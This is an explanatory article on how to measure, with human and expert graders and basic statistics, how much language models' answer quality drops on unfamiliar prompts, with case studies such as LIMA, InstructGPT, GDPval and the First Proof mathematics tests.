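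**Fail, pass or excellent**, the format in *LIMA*, is better for answering that question. An answer fails if it doesn't meet the prompt's requirements, so the testers can report how much the failure rate rises on OOD prompts. The format is coarse, and graders need to agree on what the prompt requires. One OOD prompt in *LIMA* asked the model to order a large pizza from Domino's. The model gave a placeholder for a link, explained how to order, and added that it couldn't place the order itself. One grader might fail this because the model didn't order the pizza, while another might pass it as reasonable advice.

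A **rubric** settles such cases in advance and can show which aspect of quality has dropped. For a letter about a farm tenancy, graders might check whether the answer gives the right notice period, mentions the tenant's right to compensation and uses plain language. Separate scores for each would show if the model still writes plainly but gets the notice period wrong. But whoever writes the rubric has to know the subject, and may not foresee every good answer. The rubrics for the two sets must also be equally demanding. If the farm rubric lists ten legal details and the rubric for bills lists four general points, some of the gap in scores comes from the rubrics.

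In a **pairwise comparison**, graders don't have to agree on what a 5 means, and they can pick up differences too small to change a grade. The result is purely relative, however, so a win rate against another model can't show an absolute drop in quality. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model shows why:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B stand for the quality of the two answers, and only their difference affects the win rate. Suppose model A scores 3 and model B scores 2 on in-distribution prompts, so A wins 73 per cent of the time. If both lose 2 points on OOD prompts, A still wins 73 per cent, even if both models have become useless. If A loses 1 point and B loses 2, A's win rate rises to 88 per cent although its answers have got worse.

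The simplest remedy is to collect absolute grades as well. *LIMA* did so because some of the competing models were commercial products, perhaps trained on millions of real prompts, which made the win rates hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) also recommends objective task scores in addition to win rates.

Another remedy is to compare the model's answers with human answers. If the human answers are equally good on both sets of prompts, a lower win rate against them indicates that the model's answers have got worse. Reports should also state how they count ties. In *GDPval*, for example, Claude Opus 4.1's leading score of 47.6 per cent is the share of its work that graders considered better than *or as good as* an expert's.

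### Who should do the grading

*LIMA* used crowd workers, who do short tasks online, to compare answers. Crowd workers are fairly easy to recruit in large numbers and can judge a recipe or advice on making friends about as well as the intended reader. Contractors who stay with a project can learn detailed instructions and ask about difficult cases. A lawyer is needed to judge whether a contract clause is enforceable, because neither group can do so reliably.

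An OOD prompt makes this choice harder, because it may be as unfamiliar to the grader as to the model. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This is sensible, but it can distort an OOD test. Suppose graders understand 70 of the 100 farm letters, and the answers to those deserve an average score of 4.0, while the answers to the other 30 deserve 2.5. The true average is 3.55. If the graders skip the 30, the measured average is 4.0, and the gap between the farm letters and the household bills, which average 4.2, shrinks from 0.65 to 0.2. Testers should therefore count the skipped answers in each set and send them to someone who can judge them.

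When different experts grade the two sets, differences in their strictness can affect the gap between the scores. If agricultural lawyers are half a point stricter than consumer advisers, the gap grows by half a point. The testers can compare the two groups' strictness by having both grade a few of the same answers, simple enough for either. If one group can competently grade everything, each grader should receive a mixture of both sets.

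Before grading starts, graders usually practise on answers with known grades. They then work separately, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. It also helps to ask them to explain their grades. Patwardhan and colleagues used the written explanations in *GDPval* to find that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions.

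### The InstructGPT evaluation

The evaluation of InstructGPT in 2022 is a good early example of careful grading, though it is less informative about OOD prompts than one might expect. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers had them flag sensitive passages, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. They looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes the grades more consistent, but it also makes them reflect the researchers' taste.

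Contractors graded each answer to the new customers' prompts from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to each prompt. The main result was a win rate against a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned only on example answers. For most tasks, the grading instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Contractors had put helpfulness first during training, so the final grades reflected a somewhat different standard from the one the model had learnt.

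Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had only learnt the tastes of the contractors who trained it. They hired a second group of graders from the same suppliers. These graders had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which is decent evidence that the improvement carried over to new graders.

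The informal trials with code and with languages other than English are much weaker evidence. About 96 per cent of the training prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues published a few examples, including a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and a question about a list in a short program. They chose the prompts to illustrate the model's abilities, but didn't select among its answers. They note that the answer about the program wasn't quite right, and that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. But they didn't count successes and failures, so these trials can't be used to calculate a generalisation gap. Their contractors might have struggled to grade a proper test, since some relied on a translation service even for simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

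### Experts grading professional work

*GDPval* describes how OpenAI organised expert grading in 2025. Its public part has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a piece of work by an experienced professional. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited other experts as graders. Each grader saw the request and files for a task in their own occupation and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

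Three graders judged each of a model's three answers, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The same grader sees both the human's work and the model's, so a strict grader is strict with both. This suits OOD testing, where strictness may differ between subjects.

*GDPval* uses tasks chosen to represent common professional work, so it is not an OOD test. The models also did not all work under the same conditions. The researchers used Claude through its website, to get its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. To adapt the design for OOD testing, testers could add occupations whose tasks are rare in a model's fine-tuning data, and ask the experts to mark both the human's and the model's work as fail, pass or excellent. They would then see whether the professionals also did worse on the added tasks.

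### The response drift study

A large recent study illustrates how much grading depends on what graders compare an answer with. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, a preprint by Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), 47 volunteers graded ten chatbots on 62 questions about subjects such as maths, coding, safety and professional knowledge. Each volunteer graded all 620 answers, for a total of 29,140 grades, so one strict grader couldn't put a particular chatbot at a disadvantage. The order followed a Latin square, and graders were to do no more than 60 answers per session. The study didn't divide the questions into in-distribution and OOD, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap.

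For each question, an expert wrote a reference answer of 150 to 400 words, and at least two others reviewed it. The volunteers graded how faithful each chatbot's answer was to this reference, from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (completely faithful). Aledhari and colleagues converted each grade R into a "deviation":

deviation = (5 − R) / 4

A grade of 3 is a deviation of 50 per cent.

A reference answer allows a nurse to grade an answer about software, but she can only check how closely the answer resembles the reference. Suppose the question is how a small firm should protect its customers' data, and the reference recommends backups, staff training and strong passwords. An answer that recommends encryption and restricted access may be just as good, but it would probably get a 2, the rubric's score for an answer that addresses the topic but misses the substance of the reference. Aledhari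 and colleagues acknowledge that deviation doesn't measure correctness and may partly reflect style.

They do offer evidence against the explanation from style. The gap between the two best chatbots and the other eight ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points depending on the question, even though all the references had the same neutral style. But the references also differ in content, and some may happen to make the same points as a particular chatbot. More worrying, answers closer in meaning to the reference, as measured by embeddings, received slightly *worse* grades. Embeddings are a crude measure, but if graders were judging likeness to the reference, closer answers should have received better grades.

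The study's method of collecting answers is also a weakness. The volunteers put the questions to the named chatbots themselves and later graded the saved answers with the names removed, but someone who has copied 620 answers from ten services may well recognise some of them. Each volunteer also received different answers, so a disagreement between two graders may only mean that one got a better answer. The chatbots ran on default settings, and Perplexity searched the web automatically. Four of the ten systems have release or update dates in January or February 2026, although grading began in December 2025. Refusals automatically received a 1, even where refusing might have been right, but there were only 82 of them.

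Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had deviations of 47 and 49 per cent, and the other eight systems had 78 to 81 per cent. The ranking deserves little weight. GPT-5.2's deviation on maths questions corresponds to an average grade of about 1.8 out of 5, which is hard to believe if the grades reflect whether its solutions were right. The preprint also contains inconsistencies. The text attributes Gemini's best coding results to questions 29 and 30, but the full results table lists them under questions 27 and 26. The text also gives Claude's refusal rate as 0.66 per cent, but 31 refusals in 2,914 answers is 1.06 per cent.

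A better version of the study would have one group collect answers from fixed versions of the models and another group grade them, with several graders for each answer. It would record refusals separately. It would also replace the expert's single reference answer with a list of essential points and acceptable alternatives, so that graders could give full marks to a correct answer the expert hadn't thought of.

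## Calculating robustness from the grades

Testers can calculate robustness from the grades with simple arithmetic, but two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. A drop in the average grade on out-of-distribution prompts may also come from harder prompts or from chance, and ruling those out takes more work than calculating the drop.

### Ways to measure the drop

The generalisation gap is M_ID − M_OOD, the difference between the average grades on in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The relative drop expresses the gap as a share of the in-distribution average:

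relative drop = (M_ID − M_OOD) / M_ID

The letters about household bills averaged 4.2 and those about farm tenancies 3.6, a relative drop of 14 per cent. That percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, even a worthless answer gets 1 point. If the testers subtract that point from every grade, the averages become 3.2 and 2.6, and the relative drop rises to 19 per cent, although the gap is still 0.6.

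For pairwise comparisons, the testers can calculate how the win rate changes:

change in win rate = W_OOD − W_ID

W_ID and W_OOD are the model's win rates against the same opponent on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) reports the change from W_ID to W_OOD alongside the generalisation gap. A rise means that the model's answers held up better than its opponent's on the unfamiliar prompts, even if both got worse.

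A small gap can hide a bad model. In this invented example, model A is strong and model B is weak:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on in-distribution prompts | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Average on OOD prompts | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relative drop | 13% | 10% |
| Relative drop after subtracting 1 point | 17% | 20% |

B's gap is a third of A's, yet B answers familiar prompts far worse than A answers unfamiliar ones. B's average could also fall by at most 1 point, because it starts at 2.0 and the lowest grade is 1. The relative drop doesn't show which model is more robust, because renumbering the scale to start at zero reverses their order. Testers should therefore always publish both averages with the gap.

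The gap and the change in win rate can lead to different conclusions, because the gap depends on how much quality the answers lose, while the win rate depends only on how often one answer beats the other. For example, suppose models C and D both average 4 on familiar prompts and each wins half the comparisons. On 90 OOD prompts, C scores 3 every time, while D scores 4 on 60 prompts and 1 on the other 30. Both now average 3, a gap of 1 point, but D wins two-thirds of the comparisons even though a third of its answers have become worthless. Kirk and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, also found that win rates shifted on one of their OOD sets while the gaps stayed about equal.

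### Unfamiliar prompts may simply be harder

All three measures compare performance on different prompts, and the OOD prompts may be harder even for a model trained on similar ones. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing how well programs perform when their data changes in realistic ways, illustrates this with photographs of wheat fields. A program learns to find the heads of wheat in European photographs and is then tested on North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a program trained on North American photographs would score lower there. The drop in score from Europe to North America would then exaggerate the effect of unfamiliarity.

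**People can answer the same prompts.** Suppose the firm has its advisers answer all 200 letters, and they average 4.4 on bills and 4.1 on farm tenancies. Their average drops by 0.3 points and the model's drops by 0.6, so difficulty could account for about half of the model's gap. In *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022), Collins, Wong and colleagues made this comparison for the early test with banned nouns, and found that the model's answers got worse by more than people's did.

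But people also find some subjects unfamiliar. If the advisers deal with bills all day and have never seen a farm lease, their drop reflects their inexperience as well as the difficulty of the letters, so subtracting it from the model's drop would make the model look more robust than it is. The firm could ask land agents to answer the farm letters instead, but the agents may be better or worse at their job than the advisers are at theirs. Also, a task that is hard for people can be easy for a language model, and vice versa.

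A comparison model, like Seegmiller and Preum's "oracle" models, can train on the unfamiliar kind and answer the same OOD prompts. Ideally, it trains only on the unfamiliar kind, but that takes as many examples of it as the original model had of the familiar kind. *WILDS* never had enough, so where possible it replaced part of the original training data with examples of the unfamiliar kind. On the same North American wheat photographs, a program with this mixed training scored 63.3 per cent and one trained on the original data scored 49.6 per cent. The 13.7-point difference can't be due to harder photographs, but it may be slightly too small because the program with mixed training had to learn both kinds at once.

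The firm could do the same by fine-tuning a second copy of its model on letters about both bills and farms, keeping the total number of letters the same. If the second copy scored 4.0 on the farm letters, 0.4 of the original 0.6 gap would be due to the absence of farm letters from the fine-tuning data. The other 0.2 would reflect harder letters, stricter grading or both. An outsider usually can't use this method on a commercial model, because it requires training a copy. It is also impractical for prompts that are OOD for pretraining, since it would mean pretraining a large model twice.

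A developer has a cheaper option if it can decide in advance which subjects to leave out of fine-tuning. Given 40 subjects, it could pick 30 at random for training and keep 10 for the OOD test. The two groups will be about equally hard on average, although with only 10 subjects in the test, one group could still be harder by chance. *WILDS* relies on this reasoning for photographs from wildlife cameras, where the cameras that supplied the training data were chosen at random.

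**Matched pairs of prompts** set the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, and change nothing else. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses letter puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" (The usual answer is ijl.) The researchers also made versions with scrambled alphabets, or with symbols instead of letters, that the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. On the simplest puzzles, people did fairly well in every version, while the GPT models did worse on the altered ones, especially those with symbols.

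Changing only the familiarity is hard. With a scrambled alphabet, the solver also has to look up which letter comes next, and a model might spot the analogy but fail at this step. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, disputed the conclusions critics drew from similar tests and presented evidence that language models can solve puzzles with altered alphabets too. Many real prompts also have no natural partner. The firm could pair a letter about an unpaid electricity bill with one about unpaid farm rent, but an expert would have to judge whether the two are equally hard.

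Some statistical methods instead try to separate the causes of a drop in performance after the test. Yu and colleagues describe one called DISDE, which attributes part of the drop to a change in the inputs and part to a change in how the right outputs depend on them. They add that such methods are still hard to apply to text.

### Allowing for strict graders and hard prompts

When people and a language model answer the same prompts, there are four averages to compare:

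| Who answered | Bills | Farm tenancies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Language model | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

These averages may be misleading if a strict grader happened to grade more of the farm letters. A mixed-effects model, which is a statistical formula and not a language model, can allow for this. It treats each grade as a sum:

grade = b₀ + b₁ × LM + b₂ × OOD + b₃ × LM × OOD + grader + prompt + remainder

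LM is 1 if the language model wrote the answer and 0 if an adviser did. OOD is 1 for a farm letter and 0 for a letter about bills. If we leave the allowances aside for now, b₀ is 4.4, the advisers' average on bills. The language model scores 0.2 lower than the advisers on bills, so b₁ is −0.2. The advisers score 0.3 lower on farm letters than on bills, so b₂ is −0.3. With these two effects alone, the language model would score 3.9 on farm letters. It actually scores 3.6, so b₃ is −0.3.

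The last coefficient, b₃, is called the interaction. The claim about robustness depends on it because only b₃ measures whether the language model loses more than the advisers do when the prompts change. If the model were worse than the advisers on all the prompts but just as robust, b₁ would be negative and b₃ would be zero. If the farm letters were harder for everyone by the same amount, b₂ would be negative and b₃ would still be zero.

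The grader term is an allowance for each grader's general strictness. If one grader scores half a point below the others on the same answers, her allowance will be about −0.5. The method assumes most allowances are fairly small, so it keeps a grader's estimate closer to zero if she has graded only a few answers. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study in which experts rated feedback on research ideas, used a mixed-effects model partly because some experts might consistently rate higher or lower than others. The prompt term makes the same kind of allowance for letters that are unusually hard or easy for everyone.

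If the farm set as a whole is harder, neither allowance corrects for it, and the difference goes into b₂. The formula also can't separate strictness from unfamiliarity if one group graded all the bills and another graded all the farm letters. It assumes that each grader is equally strict on every prompt. If some graders are harsher only on OOD prompts, the formula needs a further allowance for how each grader reacts to them, or the result will look more certain than it is.

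The interaction does protect against some of these problems. In Collins and colleagues' study, each grader saw prompts from only one condition, with or without banned nouns, but graded both people's and the model's answers to them. If the graders of the banned-noun prompts were stricter, they would have marked down both kinds of answer. That would have enlarged the drop for both people and the model, but largely cancelled out in the difference between the two drops.

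If the grades are pass or fail, a logistic version of the formula is used to predict the odds of failure, which are the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a logistic model with an allowance for each medical case, because the researchers had run every case 20 times. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used one to compare people with language models, treating each language model as another participant. It found an interaction, meaning that the change in prompts affected people and language models differently.

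An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose people's failure rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent on OOD prompts and a language model's rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The model's rate rises by 13 percentage points and people's by 2, but the odds of failure roughly double for both, so a logistic regression would show almost no interaction. For a firm that has to deal with the failures, the percentage points matter more.

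A missing interaction may also mean that a model had no room to get worse. In a second experiment by Collins and colleagues, the language model solved none of the hardest problems, and they suggest this may be why they found no interaction.

### How much could be due to chance

A different 100 letters would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of prompts to another:

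standard error of the gap = √(S_ID²/N_ID + S_OOD²/N_OOD)

N is the number of prompts in each set, and S is the standard deviation of their grades, which measures how spread out the grades are. If S is 0.9 for bills and 1.1 for farm letters, the standard error is 0.14. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, here from about 0.3 to 0.9. If the testers repeated the test many times with new letters, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap. The interval doesn't account for mistakes such as grading the wrong thing.

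The three grades for each letter have to be averaged first, so that N is 100 and not 300. Three grades of one answer contain less information about the model than grades of three answers to different letters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The problem seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

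Comparing answers prompt by prompt makes the result more precise. When two models answer the same prompts, or one model answers matched pairs, Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If the mean of each set of grades has a standard error of 0.10 and the correlation between the sets is 0.5, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.10. Without the pairing, it would be 0.14, and the testers would need twice as many prompts to get it down to 0.10.

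Testers who look for gaps in many subjects may find some by chance. If none of ten subjects has a real gap, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level still have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the result with the smallest p-value (0.5 per cent with ten tests) and relaxes it step by step for the others.

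### What 20 prompts could show about LIMA

The 2023 study *LIMA* is a good example of how little a small test can establish. Its researchers tested the idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of a good answer. They fine-tuned a model on 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus 250 examples, most of which they wrote themselves. If their idea was right, the model should also handle kinds of requests that were not in those 1,000 examples.

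The researchers tested the model on 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group within their team. The two groups had talked a good deal beforehand, so the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts more than a stranger's would. The researchers then graded the answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts themselves. For 43 of these prompts, the training data contained an example in a somewhat similar format, such as a letter or a request for advice. They treated the other seven as out-of-distribution (OOD) and added 13 more, for a total of 20.

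| | Fail | Pass | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random test prompts | 6 (12%) | 19 (38%) | 25 (50%) |
| 20 OOD prompts | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | 9 (45%) |

The observed failure rate was two-thirds higher on the OOD prompts. The researchers still considered the two sets of results similar and took this as a sign that the model generalises well, though they noted that the sample was small.

For small samples like these, the usual formula of 1.96 standard errors either side works badly. If none of 20 answers had failed, it would give an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, as though failure were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with known success rates, and found that even with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson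 interval. For a proportion p from n answers, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With no failures in 20 answers, it runs from 0 to 16 per cent. For LIMA, it gives a failure rate of 8 to 42 per cent on the OOD prompts and 6 to 24 per cent on the random ones.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two failure rates are the same. An interval for the difference between them is a better check. Combining the two Wilson intervals, as if the sets had no prompts in common, gives a range from 9 percentage points fewer failures on OOD prompts to 31 points more. The results can't show that performance held up, because they are compatible both with a model that handles new formats well and with one that fails far more often on them.

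The two sets share seven prompts, so the random set is partly OOD, and the fair comparison is between the 43 familiar prompts and the 20 unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't report how many of the random set's six failures were among the shared prompts, but it was at most four, because only four OOD answers failed. The failure rate on the familiar prompts was therefore between 5 per cent (2 of 43) and 14 per cent (6 of 43), and the rate on OOD prompts was 6 to 15 percentage points higher. The rise was probably larger than the 8 points in the table, since it would be only 6 points if none of the shared prompts failed, and even one failure among them would bring it to 8.

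A larger test could have settled more. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. To have 80 per cent power to tell a failure rate of 12 per cent from one of 20 per cent, the number of prompts in each group has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 325

*evalci* uses a formula of this kind. With separate groups of 50 and 20 prompts, the power is about 12 per cent, so a test of LIMA's size would miss such a difference about seven times out of eight. Comparing the model's drop with people's takes more data. If the four averages are independent and equally precise, measuring this interaction as precisely as a gap between two averages takes twice as many prompts in each set, and people have to answer them all too. Having people and the model answer the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed.

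Even 325 prompts per group would only be enough to detect a rise of 8 points in the failure rate. To claim that performance held up, testers should decide in advance how large a rise they would tolerate and check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also sets its limits in advance. If the true failure rate is 12 per cent on both kinds of prompt and the testers would tolerate a rise of up to 5 points, they need about 660 prompts per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rise is below the limit.

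## Results of human-graded tests on unfamiliar prompts

The 2022 test with banned nouns compared GPT-3 with people on ordinary and deliberately awkward prompts. Tests from 2026 give current systems much harder tasks, such as unpublished research problems, and experts grade the results. These tests measure how well a system performs on new problems, but not how much worse it does than on familiar ones, because the testers included no familiar problems.

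### Banning the obvious answers

Collins and colleagues wrote 28 planning prompts and 28 explanation prompts for the 2022 test. The planning prompts set goals ranging from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. Each explanation prompt described an event and its usual consequence, followed by a question about why things had turned out differently, such as why someone might fall over without scraping their knees.

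Ten people answered each prompt, and an expert picked out the concrete nouns in their answers. Collins and colleagues then made two harder versions of every prompt. One banned the most common of these nouns, and the other banned all of them. For instance, a request for a way to cool down in a heatwave became a request for a way to do so without an air conditioner. New groups of people answered the harder versions. Altogether, 240 people wrote 1,680 answers.

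GPT-3 answered the same prompts. Before each one, it received 12 or 15 other prompts from the same condition with human-written answers, so even in the hardest condition it had a dozen examples of how to work around a ban.

The 393 graders scored the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which were GPT-3's. Each read ten human and ten GPT-3 answers to each of three prompts. This came to about 23,600 grades, or roughly seven for each human answer and three or four for each GPT-3 answer.

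People scored higher than GPT-3 in all three conditions, on both plans and explanations. Both people and GPT-3 did worse as the bans tightened, but people's scores fell less at each step. On planning, the evidence that people got worse was fairly weak (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a drop this large about 3 times in 100). The evidence for GPT-3's drop was much stronger (p < 0.001). Collins and colleagues show the average grades only in a chart, so readers have to estimate the size of the drops.

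As a second measure of unfamiliarity, people rated how common each goal and event was. GPT-3's disadvantage was greater for uncommon goals, but Collins and colleagues found no such effect for explanations, where they consider typicality harder to assess.

Some of GPT-3's answers showed a poor grasp of the physical world. In one, blue dye didn't show up on a carpet because the carpet was white. In another, someone's knees survived a fall because their trousers were made of paper.

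Collins and colleagues didn't search GPT-3's training data to check that the harder prompts were out-of-distribution. They reasoned that banning the most common answers would force a model away from text that appeared often in its training data. This is plausible, but the banned nouns came from people's answers, not GPT-3's. If GPT-3 would have suggested a cold bath for cooling down anyway, banning air conditioners made no difference. Some prompts without bans were also unusual, such as getting a sofa onto a roof, which few people have written about. The supposedly in-distribution half of the test was therefore partly out-of-distribution, which would tend to make the measured drop in performance too small.

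GPT-3's answers also benefited from screening that the human answers did not receive. Collins and colleagues collected 30 GPT-3 answers to each prompt and kept 20. To choose them, they had 370 people rate how plausible it was that a human had written the language, and they discarded answers with a score of 2 or less out of 7. They also replaced answers with derogatory language and removed unfinished sentences.

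The screening favoured GPT-3, so it can't explain why people did better. Its effect on the drop is less certain. If 1 in 10 of GPT-3's answers to ordinary prompts and 3 in 10 of its answers to the hardest ones were gibberish, removing the worst third in both conditions would completely hide the increase in gibberish. Collins and colleagues don't report how many answers fell below the threshold in each condition. Someone using GPT-3 in 2022 would have received unscreened answers and may well have noticed a bigger drop than the graders did.

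GPT-3 was the only language model in the graded experiment. Testing one model is enough to show that a language model can be less robust than people, but Collins and colleagues conclude much more broadly that people are far more robust than "LLMs". The result also can't be applied to current models, whose developers have trained them on many kinds of constraint. Testing current models would require new goals and new bans.

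### Which kind of fine-tuning holds up better

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared the robustness of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as InstructGPT was. The main models all started from LLaMA 7B, which is now old and small.

For one task, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on more Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The articles were OOD for fine-tuning, which used only Reddit posts, but probably not for pretraining, which used a large body of web text. For the other task, they took models trained on ordinary instructions and gave them "sequential" ones, which contain several related steps. One asked the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belonged there.

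GPT-4 graded the answers by comparing each one with a reference. People wrote the references for summaries, and an older OpenAI model wrote those for instructions. The gaps are differences in the win rate against these references.

RLHF had a higher win rate than supervised fine-tuning on every set of prompts. However, the gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts was about the same for both methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval, a mixed set of instructions that Kirk and colleagues considered a milder change. RLHF's gap was much smaller only on the sequential instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have a greater advantage when prompts change more.

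They show these gaps only as bars in charts, but they give exact win rates for a small human check of the summaries. It covered 25 texts of each kind and one summary of each text by each method, 100 summaries in all. Two people judged each summary against the reference. The gaps below follow from their win rates and GPT-4's:

| Method and judge | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
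| Supervised fine-tuning, human graders | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4 | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| RLHF, human graders | 48% | 30% | 18 points |
| RLHF, GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

Supervised fine-tuning looks more robust in the human graders' figures, while RLHF looks more robust in GPT-4's. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only 25 texts of each kind and the standard error of the 10-point gap is up to 13 points. In the full test, GPT-4's figures showed similar gaps for the two methods, which also shows how unreliable such a small sample is.

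Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees well with people. On news summaries from the supervised fine-tuned model, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 72 per cent of the time. But the graders preferred the reference summary 70 per cent of the time, so a judge that always chose the reference would have agreed with them almost as often. A separate check against existing human preferences supports the conclusion better. GPT-4 matched those preferences 71.7 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5 per cent for news, about as often as people agreed with one another.

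The most interesting result, that RLHF copes better with sequential instructions, has less support. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers to instructions and had no people check them, relying on earlier evidence that GPT-4 grades such answers much as people do. That evidence didn't cover their new set of sequential instructions. GPT-4 may also have favored the RLHF models' answers because they tend to be longer. Human graders might confirm the result, but this experiment can't settle it.

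In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts of fewer than 245 words and tested them on longer ones. They also split the posts by emotional tone and by forum. For supervised fine-tuning, only the change in length lowered performance much. Splitting one collection this way gives good control over what changes, but a reward model graded the outputs rather than people.

### Research problems that nobody has published

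For current models, some testers use questions whose answers exist only in a researcher's notes.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research in February 2026. They already had proofs of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions on a language model. Before choosing the ten, they had tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for at least 3 days and OpenAI for at least 30. They did no formal grading, so they say this first batch shouldn't count as a benchmark.

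The second batch, in June, was a proper graded test. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems from other mathematicians, who had proofs of up to eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that retained no data. The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls one or more language models, often many times, and combines the results. Each system had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help.

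Thirty mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields graded the proofs, with two or three grading each proof. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. The graders could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor, and the proof could still pass, if the grader would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction. Graders had to give a correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was, so the grade mainly measures correctness.

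In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used research questions from two machine learning papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

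An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, without the paper itself, and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It also had $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version on a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They preferred it to ordinary peer review because conference reviewers often lack the time and expertise to check a paper closely.

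### What the experts concluded

The mathematicians graded 39 solutions in the second batch instead of 40, because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem. On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system's solution passed. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. The figure of 7 out of 10 combines the best results of four systems, so it should not be read as the success rate of any one of them.

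The graders noticed that many proofs explained the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some of these proofs supported a crucial claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Someone without training in the field would have had little chance of spotting these problems.

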